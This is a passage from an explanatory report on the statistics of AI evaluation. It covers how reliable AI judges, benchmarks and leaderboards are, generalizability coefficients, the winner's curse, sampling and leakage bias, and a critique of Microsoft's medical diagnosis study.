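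The original test requires the same people to mark every example, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human marks for each example, replaces one with the AI mark and measures how much agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement to grow by at most 10%. About 100 examples were often enough.

One study tested 18 AI models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, and the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%). Letting each judge use its best prompt raised this to 47.3%, though some of the increase may be due to luck in picking the best of several attempts. Results varied greatly by task: with the standard prompt, every judge passed on one dataset and none passed on four others. On one of those four, about loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, and replacing one person's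 marks with those of the best AI judge lowered it to 0.61.

One image dataset came with correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picks out accurate judges. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test is less informative when people hardly agree with each other, and Omar and colleagues recommend it only if human agreement is at least 0.2. They also acknowledge that no test based on human marks can rule out a bias that people and the AI judge share.

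A pass supports replacing one person on a panel, but the firm may want to replace all its lawyers. If one AI judge replaces three lawyers, its strictness and preferences affect the whole average instead of a third of it. The usual test also pools answers from every model, so a judge could pass while overrating one model and underrating another. To choose between two models, the firm should compare the AI judge with its lawyers separately on each model's answers. A bias small enough to be harmless when marking single answers could still be as large as the gap between the models.

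## How reliable are current benchmarks and leaderboards?

A benchmark has no single reliability. As the law firm's G-study showed, the coefficient falls when only close rivals take the test, even if the error stays the same. Suppose a benchmark's relative error has a standard deviation of 2 points:

| Models compared | Standard deviation of real differences | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and strong models together | 8 points | 64 / (64 + 4) = 0.94 |
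| One generation of models | 4 points | 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.80 |
| The leading models | 2 points | 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50 |
| The closest rivals | 1 point | 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20 |

Each time the spread between models halves, the variance of their real differences falls to a quarter.

Leaderboards usually mix all these groups. *Coding Agents Have Converged* counts 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which solved between 2 and 396 of the 500 problems. If their scores were spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation would be 23 points. The choice of tasks adds an error of at most 2.2 points, so the coefficient would be 0.99. With the same error, entries spread evenly over only 4 points would have a coefficient of 0.21. The actual coefficient for close rivals would be somewhat higher, because they all attempt the same problems and some of the error cancels. Still, a high coefficient for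 a whole leaderboard is little evidence about the order of its first ten entries.

### Benchmarks that models have nearly solved

Reliability also depends on how the difficulty of the tasks compares with a model's ability. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives a formula for reliability at a particular ability $\theta$, measured in log-odds as in the Rasch model:

$$\rho(\theta)=1-\frac{1}{I(\theta)\,\sigma^2_p}\qquad\qquad I(\theta)=\sum_j P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr)$$

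Here $P_j(\theta)$ is the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ solves task $j$, and $\sigma^2_p$ is the variance of ability among the models. The sum $I(\theta)$ is the test information, and $1/I(\theta)$ is the error variance of the estimated ability. A task adds the most information, 0.25, when the model has an even chance of solving it, and almost none when success is nearly certain.

The table applies the formula to 100 equally hard tasks and models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 1. The last two columns show how much a model's score would rise if its ability increased by half a unit, and the standard error of the score.

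| Tasks solved | Test information | Reliability | Rise in score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0.96 | 12.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 9 | 0.89 | 3.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 97% | 2.9 | 0.66 | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 99% | 1.0 | about 0 | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |

As scores approach 100%, the gaps between models shrink faster than the error bars, so models become harder to tell apart even though the small error bars can make the benchmark look precise. An overall reliability coefficient can hide this problem if the leaderboard still includes many weaker models, for which the tasks are informative.

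*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest that seems achievable. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below that score, it calls the benchmark stagnant. Reaching human performance doesn't count as saturation, because models above that level may still differ measurably. A saturated benchmark needs harder tasks or stricter scoring, while a stagnant one may only need more tasks of the same kind. On Humanity's First Exam, for example, requiring 16 correct answers out of 16 spread out the leaders.

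Tasks that separate strong models are hard to find because their difficulty is itself an estimate. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) calculated how informative each benchmark question was at five levels of ability. When the calculation treated the estimated difficulties as exact, the information fell almost to zero for many questions, especially for the weakest and strongest models. Averaging over a range of plausible difficulties largely avoided this. The two methods also produced different rankings of the questions, with a correlation of 0.28 for fairly weak models and −0.40 for fairly strong ones. An evaluator who keeps only the most informative questions could therefore end up with quite different tests, depending on the method.

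### Which benchmarks have published coefficients?

Very few do. The largest set comes from the study of agent leaderboards by Hardy and colleagues, which covers 13 benchmarks from a collection called the Harbor Index as well as the nine described earlier. They calculated one coefficient for ranking complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, and another for ranking the models themselves. With $h$ for harness, the coefficient for systems is

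$$\frac{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_h+\sigma^2_{ph}}{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_h+\sigma^2_{ph}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{pt}+\sigma^2_{th}+\sigma^2_{pth,e}}{n_t}}$$

The coefficient for models is the ordinary generalizability coefficient, with harnesses in place of judges. If a harness suits one model especially well, that advantage counts as error in the coefficient for models but as a real difference in the coefficient for systems. Across benchmarks, the coefficients ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. A customer who will use a model in the harness that the leaderboard tested can therefore trust the ranking much more than one who plans to build different software around the model.

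More tasks would help the second customer very little. Even with unlimited tasks, no coefficient for models would rise by more than 0.097, so the lowest would stay below 0.25. The estimates for models are also imprecise, because each of the nine original benchmarks had only two or three harnesses. The figures for systems are high partly because of the range of models in the data, which counts the same model at high and minimal reasoning effort as two models.

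These coefficients describe how well a benchmark ranks models on other tasks of the same kind. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the tasks in a single benchmark rank models across many kinds of agent work with a reliability of only about 0.44, and that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise this to 0.75.

*The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own certainty, reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.56. Alpha is the generalizability coefficient for an average over tasks when every model does every task. The figure comes from eight models and five task scores, and by the usual formula its 95% interval runs from below zero to about 0.90. The paper describes the test as exploratory, and the tasks are meant to measure different abilities, so a low alpha isn't necessarily a fault.

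There appears to be no published generalizability coefficient for Chatbot Arena, AILuminate or METR's time horizons. There also appears to be none that covers tasks, prompts, judges and occasions together for any widely used benchmark. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separates the variance due to prompts, temperature and interactions. Confidence intervals, such as those NIST calculated, show the error in a score but not how large that error is relative to the differences between models.

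A G-study of the full SWE-bench Verified would be difficult to run from the public records. Only 61 of the 134 submissions in *Coding Agents Have Converged* had a single usable model label, and even those labels were inconsistent, with one model appearing as both "claude-sonnet-4" and "claude-4-sonnet". Cleaning up the names by hand gave 30 models and 34 harnesses, but only 55 of the 1,020 possible pairs had results, and only five had more than one submission.

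### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, has much more complete data. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed 4,287 submissions up to March 2025. The leaderboard tested models on the same six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, two kinds of reasoning and instruction following. The study divided the variance of the scores, with one score per submission and benchmark, as follows:

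| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% |
| Contributor, mainly the account that submitted the model | 9% |
| Architecture, meaning the base model's family and generation | 4% |
| Deployment, such as the type of tuning | 2% |
| Interactions that involve the benchmark | 15% |
| Other interactions | 12% |
| Residual | 15% |

The 43% reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which cancel out of a ranking when every model takes all six. The residual and the interactions with the benchmark don't cancel. If we count them as error and the other 27% as real differences between kinds of model, a ranking from one benchmark would have a coefficient of 0.48, and a ranking from the average of six would have 0.85. This is rough, because the residual also includes real differences between submissions of the same kind.

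Hardy and colleagues found that contributors explained more of the variance than architecture did under every grouping they tried. They point out that this variance isn't random, since contributors differ in their data, computing power and training methods. It counts as noise only for someone who wants to compare architectures.

They also estimated each model's general ability, meaning whatever raises its results on all six benchmarks, using a statistical model that accounted for size, tuning and contributor. Ranks based on this estimate had a correlation of 0.86 with the published ranks, and about 90% of the models in the published top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the published top 1% stayed there after the adjustment, compared with 64% of those in the bottom 1%.

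A correlation of 0.86 doesn't by itself explain such a large turnover at the top. If the scores followed normal distributions and random error caused all the changes in rank, about half of the top 1% would have stayed there. Something more systematic probably affected the leading entries, possibly tuning for particular benchmarks. For example, models with a chat template, a fixed format for conversations, tended to do better on the instruction-following benchmark than their general ability would predict, but worse on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. The published average includes gains on single benchmarks that the adjusted ranking leaves out, so a model that fell in the adjusted ranking may still deserve its published score.

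The data cover older open-weight models, so the shares may differ for today's leading systems. The study also did not include judges or occasions as facets.

### Related tasks and related models

Most reliability formulas assume that tasks are independent once a model's ability is taken into account. Hardy and colleagues found that this assumption fails on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They tried six ways of explaining the results by underlying abilities, and each left some pairs of questions correlated. A shared answer format could cause this, because a model that handles the format badly would lose points on every question that uses it.

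Such dependence can make a test look more reliable than it is. Suppose that real differences in ability have a variance of 16 squared points, differences in handling the answer format add 4, and all other error adds 1. If every task uses the same format, a G-study can't separate the first two, so it gives a coefficient of 20/21, or 0.95. The correct figure for ability alone is 16/21, or 0.76. Adding more tasks in the same format would reduce only the variance from other error, which is already the smallest of the three.

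Whole benchmarks can overlap too. When Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, their more flexible statistical models still fitted the results well. All six statistical models underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related. Good results on six such benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence than six independent successes.

The models on a leaderboard are often related as well. Many submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, and they are likely to share strengths and mistakes. With $n$ independent models and normally distributed abilities, an estimate of the variance between models has a relative standard error of about

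$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}$$

For the 4,281 submissions in the main analysis, this gives a relative standard error of 2%. But they belong to only 54 families of models, and 54 independent models would give 19%. The true figure lies somewhere between. In a small study, even a few related models can seriously reduce precision. *The Metacognitive Probe* estimates that its eight models amount to about five independent ones, which would raise the relative standard error from 53% to 71%.

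### Rankings from votes

Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of tasks. It turns its users' votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss in the ranking.

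| Source of results | Results removed to change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
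| MT-Bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. When those votes were removed, it passed another version of GPT-4 to take first place. Upsets like these have a large effect because a result changes a model's score in proportion to how far it differs from the prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, one defeat lowers its score about as much as 19 wins raise it.

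These are worst cases, since Huang and colleagues picked the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would almost never have changed the leader. The result mainly shows how close the top two models were, and the basketball ranking was nearly as fragile. Even so, it is a good reason not to give much weight to first place on such a leaderboard.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was sturdier because it has expert judges and carefully designed questions. Another possible reason is that it compared only six models, which may have been further apart. Rankings based on AI judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on human votes. The Chatbot Arena data date from when versions of GPT-4 led the ranking, so the exact figures don't apply to today's leaders.

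### Choosing the highest score

The model at the top of a leaderboard has usually had some luck as well as ability, so its score tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this effect by simulating smaller tests. For SWE-bench Verified, each simulation draws 268 tasks at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, and ranks all the models on them. The excess is the top model's score on the drawn tasks minus its score on the full benchmark. The paper averages this excess over 5,000 draws and multiplies the result by √(268/500), because a larger test leaves less room for luck.

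In Xu and colleagues' snapshot of 173 entries, two tied for first place with 79.2%. Correcting for an estimated inflation of 0.9 points lowers both scores to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. In the simulated tests, the two leaders each came first about 30% of the time and the third-placed entry 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group that they could not reliably rank from the data.

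Across 14 benchmarks, the inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and 12 of the benchmarks had more than one model in the leading group. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points, but it accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks. Random variation between runs and differences between harnesses would add uncertainty. These removed the clear gaps between neighbours in the ranking on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

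Submitting many variants of a model and publishing only the best result inflates a score in the same way as choosing the best of several prompts. In 2025, Singh and colleagues reported that 27 private variants of Meta's Llama 4 had competed on Chatbot Arena before its launch. If $K$ variants are equally good, the expected gain from publishing the best is

$$E[\max(Z_1,\ldots,Z_K)]\times\sigma$$

where the $Z$ values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error in a score. For 27 variants, the first factor is about 2.0. Messing estimated the gain in Elo points, the scale on which Chatbot Arena reports its scores, from the 4,676 matches described earlier. He then projected it to 3,464 votes per model, the median number at launch on the live leaderboard:

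| Who decides the matches | Gain in the sample (median of 163 matches per model) | Projected gain at 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 points | 10 points |
| One AI judge with one prompt | 56 points | 41 points |
| Average of three AI judges and five prompts | 32 points | 7 points |

With human voters, nearly all the error comes from which people vote on which matches. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so going from 163 votes to 3,464 multiplies it by √(163/3464), or 0.22, and cuts the gain from 45 points to 10. The error from relying on one judge and one prompt doesn't shrink with more matches, and it accounts for almost all of the remaining 41 points. A 41-point lead on the usual Elo scale means an expected win rate of 56% against a model that is actually just as good, compared with 51% for a 10-point lead.

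The projection for a single AI judge assumes that the developer can take advantage of the choice of judge and prompt as well as luck in the matches. This is easiest when a company runs the test and reports the result itself. A leaderboard that fixed the judge and prompt for everyone would reduce this advantage, though some variants might still happen to suit that judge. If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain from choosing the best is a real improvement, but measuring that part requires a new test of the chosen variant.

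## When does a result hold beyond the conditions tested?

Most evaluations use one judge, one prompt and one harness throughout. If the judge favors one model's style, or the harness suits that model, its scores rise on every task, and the increase looks the same as greater ability. The usual statistics can't detect this error, and some improve because of it.

### A judge who never changes

Suppose one lawyer marks six models' answers to 100 assignments. An analysis by model and task can't separate her leanings from the models' quality, so it gives an apparent coefficient of

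$$\frac{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_{pj}}{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_{pj}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{pt}+\sigma^2_{ptj,e}}{n_t}}$$

With the variance components from the firm's G-study, the coefficient is 0.050/0.052, or 0.96. For a ranking that should also hold with a different lawyer, it is 0.040/0.052, or 0.77.

Extra tasks make the problem worse. The last column of the table gives the chance that a paired comparison of this one lawyer's marks would find a significant difference, at the 5% level, between two models that are equally good on average over all lawyers.

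| Tasks | Apparent coefficient | Coefficient for a new judge | Chance of a false difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.9996 | 0.80 | 93% |

Random noise partly hides the lawyer's leaning when there are 25 tasks, but a test with 10,000 tasks measures it so precisely that it nearly always shows up in the results as a difference in ability.

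Messing found the same pattern in simulations based on Chatbot Arena matches. The 95% intervals from one judge and one wording were reasonably accurate with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches only 78% of them contained the average over all three judges and five wordings.

The effects of hidden conditions also add up, and the more they distort the ranking, the more reliable the test looks. Suppose the prompt, the harness and the day shift the models' relative scores as much as the lawyer does, with a variance of 0.010 each. For 100 tasks, the apparent coefficient rises to 0.98, while the coefficient for a new lawyer, prompt, harness and day falls to 0.49.

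### Clark's words and Yarkoni's crisis

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this error in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Researchers would compare, for example, how fast people read a few nouns and a few verbs. Their statistical tests treated the participants as a sample but the words as all the words in the language. If the chosen verbs happened to be hard to read, the researchers would conclude that verbs in general were hard to read, and testing more participants would make them more certain.

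Clark wanted a result to hold across both people and words. He proposed combining two F statistics, each of which compares an effect with the noise around it. $F_1$ measures the noise across participants and $F_2$ measures it across words:

$$\min F'=\frac{F_1F_2}{F_1+F_2}$$

An effect with $F_1=12$ and $F_2=5$ would usually pass each test separately, since the threshold is about 4 in large samples. The combined value is 3.5, so the researcher couldn't claim that the effect holds for new people reading new words.

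Tal Yarkoni's *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) extended the argument to every condition of an experiment. One of his examples is a finding that people are worse at recognizing a face after describing it. Dozens of laboratories jointly repeated the experiment, but all showed participants the same film of a robbery. Their large sample gave a precise estimate for that film but almost no information about other faces. Yarkoni argued that psychologists routinely make broad claims from studies that vary only the participants.

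His critics disagreed about the remedy, and some denied that there was a crisis. Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, object that nobody can define the full set of possible ways to measure a psychological concept. This is a strong objection to claims that a model is good at "reasoning", because nobody could list every fair test of it. It matters less to the law firm, which can name the lawyers who will check the work and the software they will use.

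*Observing effects in various contexts won’t give us general psychological theories* (2021) argues that generalization comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common, and that repeating an observation in many settings can't replace such theories. For instance, the firm might learn that a model fails whenever a case file is longer than it can process at once. The firm could then predict failures on long files it had never tried, which a thousand successes with short files would not have revealed. But few explanations of AI performance are that exact, so evaluators still have to vary the conditions. *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022) is more optimistic and recommends widening claims gradually, partly by combining the results of many studies.

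Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) argued that many narrow experiments need only show that something can happen. Mook gave the example of Harry Harlow's infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth figure even when a wire one supplied the milk. The result counted against the theory that infants become attached to their mothers only because mothers feed them, even though the monkeys weren't a random sample and their cage didn't resemble a forest.

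Narrow claims are also legitimate, and Yarkoni recommends more cautious conclusions. But narrow claims are hard to keep narrow once other people use them. Brewin (2022) warns that psychologists' sweeping statements about memory, such as "memory decays with time", have begun to appear in legal judgments and guidance documents.

### What one success proves

If a model finds a precedent that all the firm's lawyers had missed, it can find such precedents at least sometimes. The firm can establish this without a random sample of assignments, but it must rule out other explanations, such as a hint in the prompt, a marking error or a copy of the answer in the training data. A lucky guess must also be unlikely, so one correct answer to a four-option question is weak evidence.

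The same success gives little information about how often the model would succeed. If it finds the precedent once in 200 runs, Wilson's 95% interval for its success rate is 0.09% to 2.8%, and that interval applies only to this assignment under these settings. Failures are weaker evidence than successes about what is possible, because a model that fails 200 times with one prompt may succeed with another prompt or with better tools.

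The use of a result determines whether it matters that a model can succeed at all or how often it succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts. A lawyer who makes one attempt for each client would find it useless. An attacker trying to break into a computer system who can tell when an attempt has worked may only need one success, and 200 independent attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one. A safety team therefore has good reason to report a single verified success, while a buyer needs to know the model's success rate on work like the buyer's.

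The same is true of faults. One invented citation proves that a model can invent citations, but the firm can't judge from that one case how much checking the model's work will need.

### Are benchmark tasks a sample of anything?

Benchmark makers rarely draw tasks at random from a defined population. They often use convenience sampling, collecting whatever is available, such as old exam questions or public software bugs, and keeping what they can score easily. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that more than a quarter used convenience sampling. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

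One review gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score may not predict how well it performs with awkward ones.

NIST's generalized accuracy refers to a wider set of questions than those tested. For a convenience sample, that set is hypothetical and consists of the questions that the same people might have collected in the same way. Extending the result to "legal research" or "mathematics" requires an argument that the collected tasks resemble the rest of the field, and no interval measures the strength of that argument.

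Suppose a share $u$ of the firm's real work is of a kind that its test leaves out, perhaps because the answers are hard to mark. If the model's accuracy is $a_c$ on the kinds covered and $a_o$ on those omitted, the test overstates its overall accuracy by

$$u\,(a_c-a_o)$$

The number of tasks doesn't appear in this formula. If the model scores 71% on the kinds of work the test covers but would score 40% on the 30% of work left out, its overall accuracy is 61.7%, and the test score is 9.3 points too high. Adding ten thousand assignments of the kinds already covered would narrow the interval around 71% but leave this bias in place. A random sample of 27 assignments from all the firm's work would have a typical error about as large as the bias.

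If the firm knows nothing about the omitted 30%, its results are compatible with any overall accuracy from 50% to 80%. Testing even a few of the omitted assignments would help narrow that range. Messing makes a similar point about a test for toxic language that leaves out coded hate speech. Such a test would give a precise estimate of an incomplete quantity. Survey researchers call this problem coverage error.

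Leaked tasks cause a different bias. Suppose 20 of the firm's 100 assignments were in the model's training data, and the model answers 95% of those acceptably but only 65% of the new ones. Its score is then

$$0.20\times 95\%+0.80\times 65\%=71\%$$

The model would do slightly worse on new assignments than the rival that scored 66%, if none of the rival's tasks had leaked. Assignments written after the model's training would correct the ranking, but more assignments from the same published casebook wouldn't, because they would probably include the same share of leaked ones.

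Models can keep largely the same ranking on new tasks even when their scores fall. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two well-known image collections, closely following the original methods. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on one collection and by 3 to 15 on the other, but models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too.

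Unlike most benchmark makers, the law firm could sample its tasks at random, because it keeps a record of past assignments. It could draw 100 of them, including any that are tedious to mark. These would represent last year's work rather than next year's, but the firm would know exactly what it had sampled.

### How often do conclusions fail?

Researchers can repeat an analysis with different models and prompts to find out how often fixing these choices leads to wrong conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did this for 37 social science labelling tasks in *Large Language Model Hacking*. In one task, a model labels sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher could then use the labels to test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing statements than Labour ones.

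Baumann and colleagues had 18 models label the texts, with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of AI labels. An AI-based result was wrong if it found an effect that the human labels didn't show, missed one that they did show, or reversed its direction. The overall risk is an average that gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect:

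$$\text{risk}=\frac{\text{false effects}+\text{missed effects}+\text{reversed effects}}{2}$$

The first term is a share of the hypotheses without an effect, and the other two are shares of those with one. The risk was about 31% for the largest models and 50% for the smallest. Randomly declaring an effect half the time, in a random direction, would give a risk of about 62%, so even the largest models still had half the risk of random guessing.

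The 31% figure can't be taken as the share of published findings based on AI labels that are false. Many of the tested hypotheses were simple comparisons, such as between texts that contain a certain keyword and texts that don't. The error rate was highest, at almost 70%, for results close to the threshold for statistical significance. A second set of human labels might also have changed whether some of these results counted as errors, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the human-based results are themselves estimates. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind today's best.

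Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, which made the test easier for the models. The risk that AI labels would lead to a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some classifications of ideology and framing. Even when the conclusion was right, the estimated effect size was off by 41 to 77% on average, depending on the size of the model.

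The study also measured how often a researcher could get a misleading result by searching for one. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false effect. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68%. Misleading results are therefore easy to find, but the 31% is closer to the risk for an honest researcher who picks one reasonable combination.

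Careful prompt wording did little to prevent errors. In an analysis of what predicts them, differences between tasks accounted for 21% of the explained variance and prompt design for less than 1%. Human labels helped more, and using only 100 of them kept false effects to about 10%, but a sample that small misses many real effects. Even with 1,000 human labels and no AI labels, the overall risk of error was about 20%.

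Researchers often recommend AI labels without such checks. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested AI labelling for social science or gave advice on it. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those did not address validation. Only a few mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions later in the analysis.

### Microsoft's medical study

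In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced large leads over generalist physicians on two sets of cases:

| Simulated cases | AI system correct | Physicians correct | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
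| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how the hard cases work. It turns 304 published cases into step-by-step encounters, in which a language model called the Gatekeeper releases information from the case file only when the AI system or the physician asks for it. This is more demanding than a test that gives all the facts at the start, because the system has to decide what to ask and when to stop.

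The results are good evidence that an AI system can diagnose simulated cases much better than generalists who may consult reference materials. Chance in the choice of cases is unlikely to explain the lead, because with 304 cases it would give the 83% a standard error of only about 2 points. The fixed conditions of the test probably can't explain the whole lead either. On Terminal-Bench, the interaction between models and harnesses had a spread of 3.5 points. A similar effect from the Gatekeeper would be far too small to reverse a lead of 33 points.

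The size of the lead is less certain, because it depends on both the cases and the physicians' working conditions. The AI system's accuracy was 3 points lower on the emergency cases than on the hard ones, while the physicians' was 11 points higher. In the 2025 preprint, the system was four times as accurate as physicians who had to work without reference materials. In the 2026 study, it was 2.3 times as accurate on the hard cases as physicians who could look things up. The two studies may differ in other ways, but physicians' access to references is part of what the comparison measures.

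Two sets of cases are also too few to predict the lead on a third kind, such as routine visits to a family doctor. If we treat the two leads as a sample, the standard formula predicts a lead of 40 points, plus or minus 154, which rules out nothing. Any prediction for these visits has to come from medical knowledge about how they differ from the cases tested. The emergency cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of records from a single Boston hospital, so the lead on emergency cases is also untested at other hospitals.

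The choice of physicians also limits the claim. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), points out that specialists or teams from several fields usually handle such complex cases, and that the study didn't include such specialists. It adds that much of the system's accuracy came from the underlying models, the best of which were GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the preprint, Microsoft's method of coordinating the agents raised the accuracy of various models by 11 points on average. The lead over physicians is therefore evidence mostly about the models and only partly about the system Microsoft built around them.

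Diagnosis is also only one part of medical work. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study of 21 models on 29 standardized cases. All models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the conditions a doctor should consider before settling on one. A test that scored only the final answer would not have shown this weakness.

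Press coverage kept some of these limits and dropped others. Revell's (2026) headline, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, gives both the type of doctor and the type of case. 凤凰网 opens by saying that the system was 1.7 times as accurate as human doctors on common emergency cases, without saying which doctors. Microsoft's own title uses the phrase "medical superintelligence", which goes well beyond both sets of cases.

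Something similar happened with another *Science* study of AI and physicians. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praises the paper but calls the first sentence of its press release too optimistic. According to the release, the AI had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, but its task was to suggest possible diagnoses as a second opinion, without making real-time decisions or managing patients.

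EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation didn't establish any effect on patients' health, and that the company plans a hospital study. Real patients forget symptoms, volunteer information nobody asked for and sometimes have nothing wrong with them. A hospital study could test whether the system remains accurate with such patients. To show that the system makes patients better off, the study would also have to follow their treatment and recovery, and compare doctors who use the system with doctors who don't.

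## How should a fixed budget be divided?

An evaluator can spend money on new tasks, more judges, extra prompt wordings or repeated runs. The best mix depends on what each one costs and how much of the error it removes. A sensible order of work is:

1. State the claim that the score should support, and whether it concerns a ranking or a level.
2. List the facets that the claim covers, and decide which are random and which are fixed.
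3. Run a small crossed pilot that varies every random facet.
4. Estimate the variance components from the pilot.
5. Use the components to project the error of the designs that the budget allows.
6. Choose a design and run it.
7. Report the components along with the score.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes draft guidance that follows the same broad order of objectives, tests, then analysis and reporting. The claim comes first because it determines what counts as error. For example, testing several prompt wordings would waste money if the law firm will always use the same template.

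The last step lets others work out how reliable a different design would be. Messing also recommends reporting the exact prompts, the model version and date, the temperature and the number of repeats. Researchers who tried several prompts only as a check can often estimate some components from results they already have.

### How large should the pilot be?

For a single model and judge, Messing suggests a pilot of at least 30 tasks, each worded three ways and run five times per wording, for a total of at least 450 model calls. This can show how much scores vary with wording and between repeated runs, but not how much they depend on the judge, so he recommends including a broad set of plausible judges when AI models do the scoring.

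A pilot for a ranking also needs several models, because a pilot with one model can't show whether some judges favor particular models. Anand points out that earlier studies, including Messing's, treat the task as the object of measurement, so they measure the quality of the labels rather than how well a benchmark separates models.

A pilot needs fewer tasks than one might expect. The table applies the earlier formula for the precision of a variance component to the law firm's six models:

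| Pilot | Marks | Standard error of model-by-task (0.120) | Standard error of model-by-judge (0.010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 assignments, 3 lawyers | 1,800 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 30 assignments, 3 lawyers | 540 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| 30 assignments, 6 lawyers | 1,080 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

Dropping 70 assignments hardly affects the estimate for judges, which depends mainly on the number of lawyers and models. The third pilot gives a better estimate for judges than the first, with 40% fewer marks, and its estimate for tasks is still good enough for planning.

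Messing tested how well a small pilot can predict the error of a larger study. Three AI judges had assessed the political leaning of 150 items under five wordings, once on a five-point scale and once by comparing answers in pairs. As the pilot, he used 30 items and three wordings, about an eighth of the data, to project the error variance of the full design. For the paired comparisons, the projection was within 5.8% of the value from the full data. For the five-point scale, it was 25.5% too low, which makes the standard error about 14% too small. Both projections led to the right choice of what to add. But the pilot was part of the data it was used to predict, so projections from a separate pilot might be less accurate.

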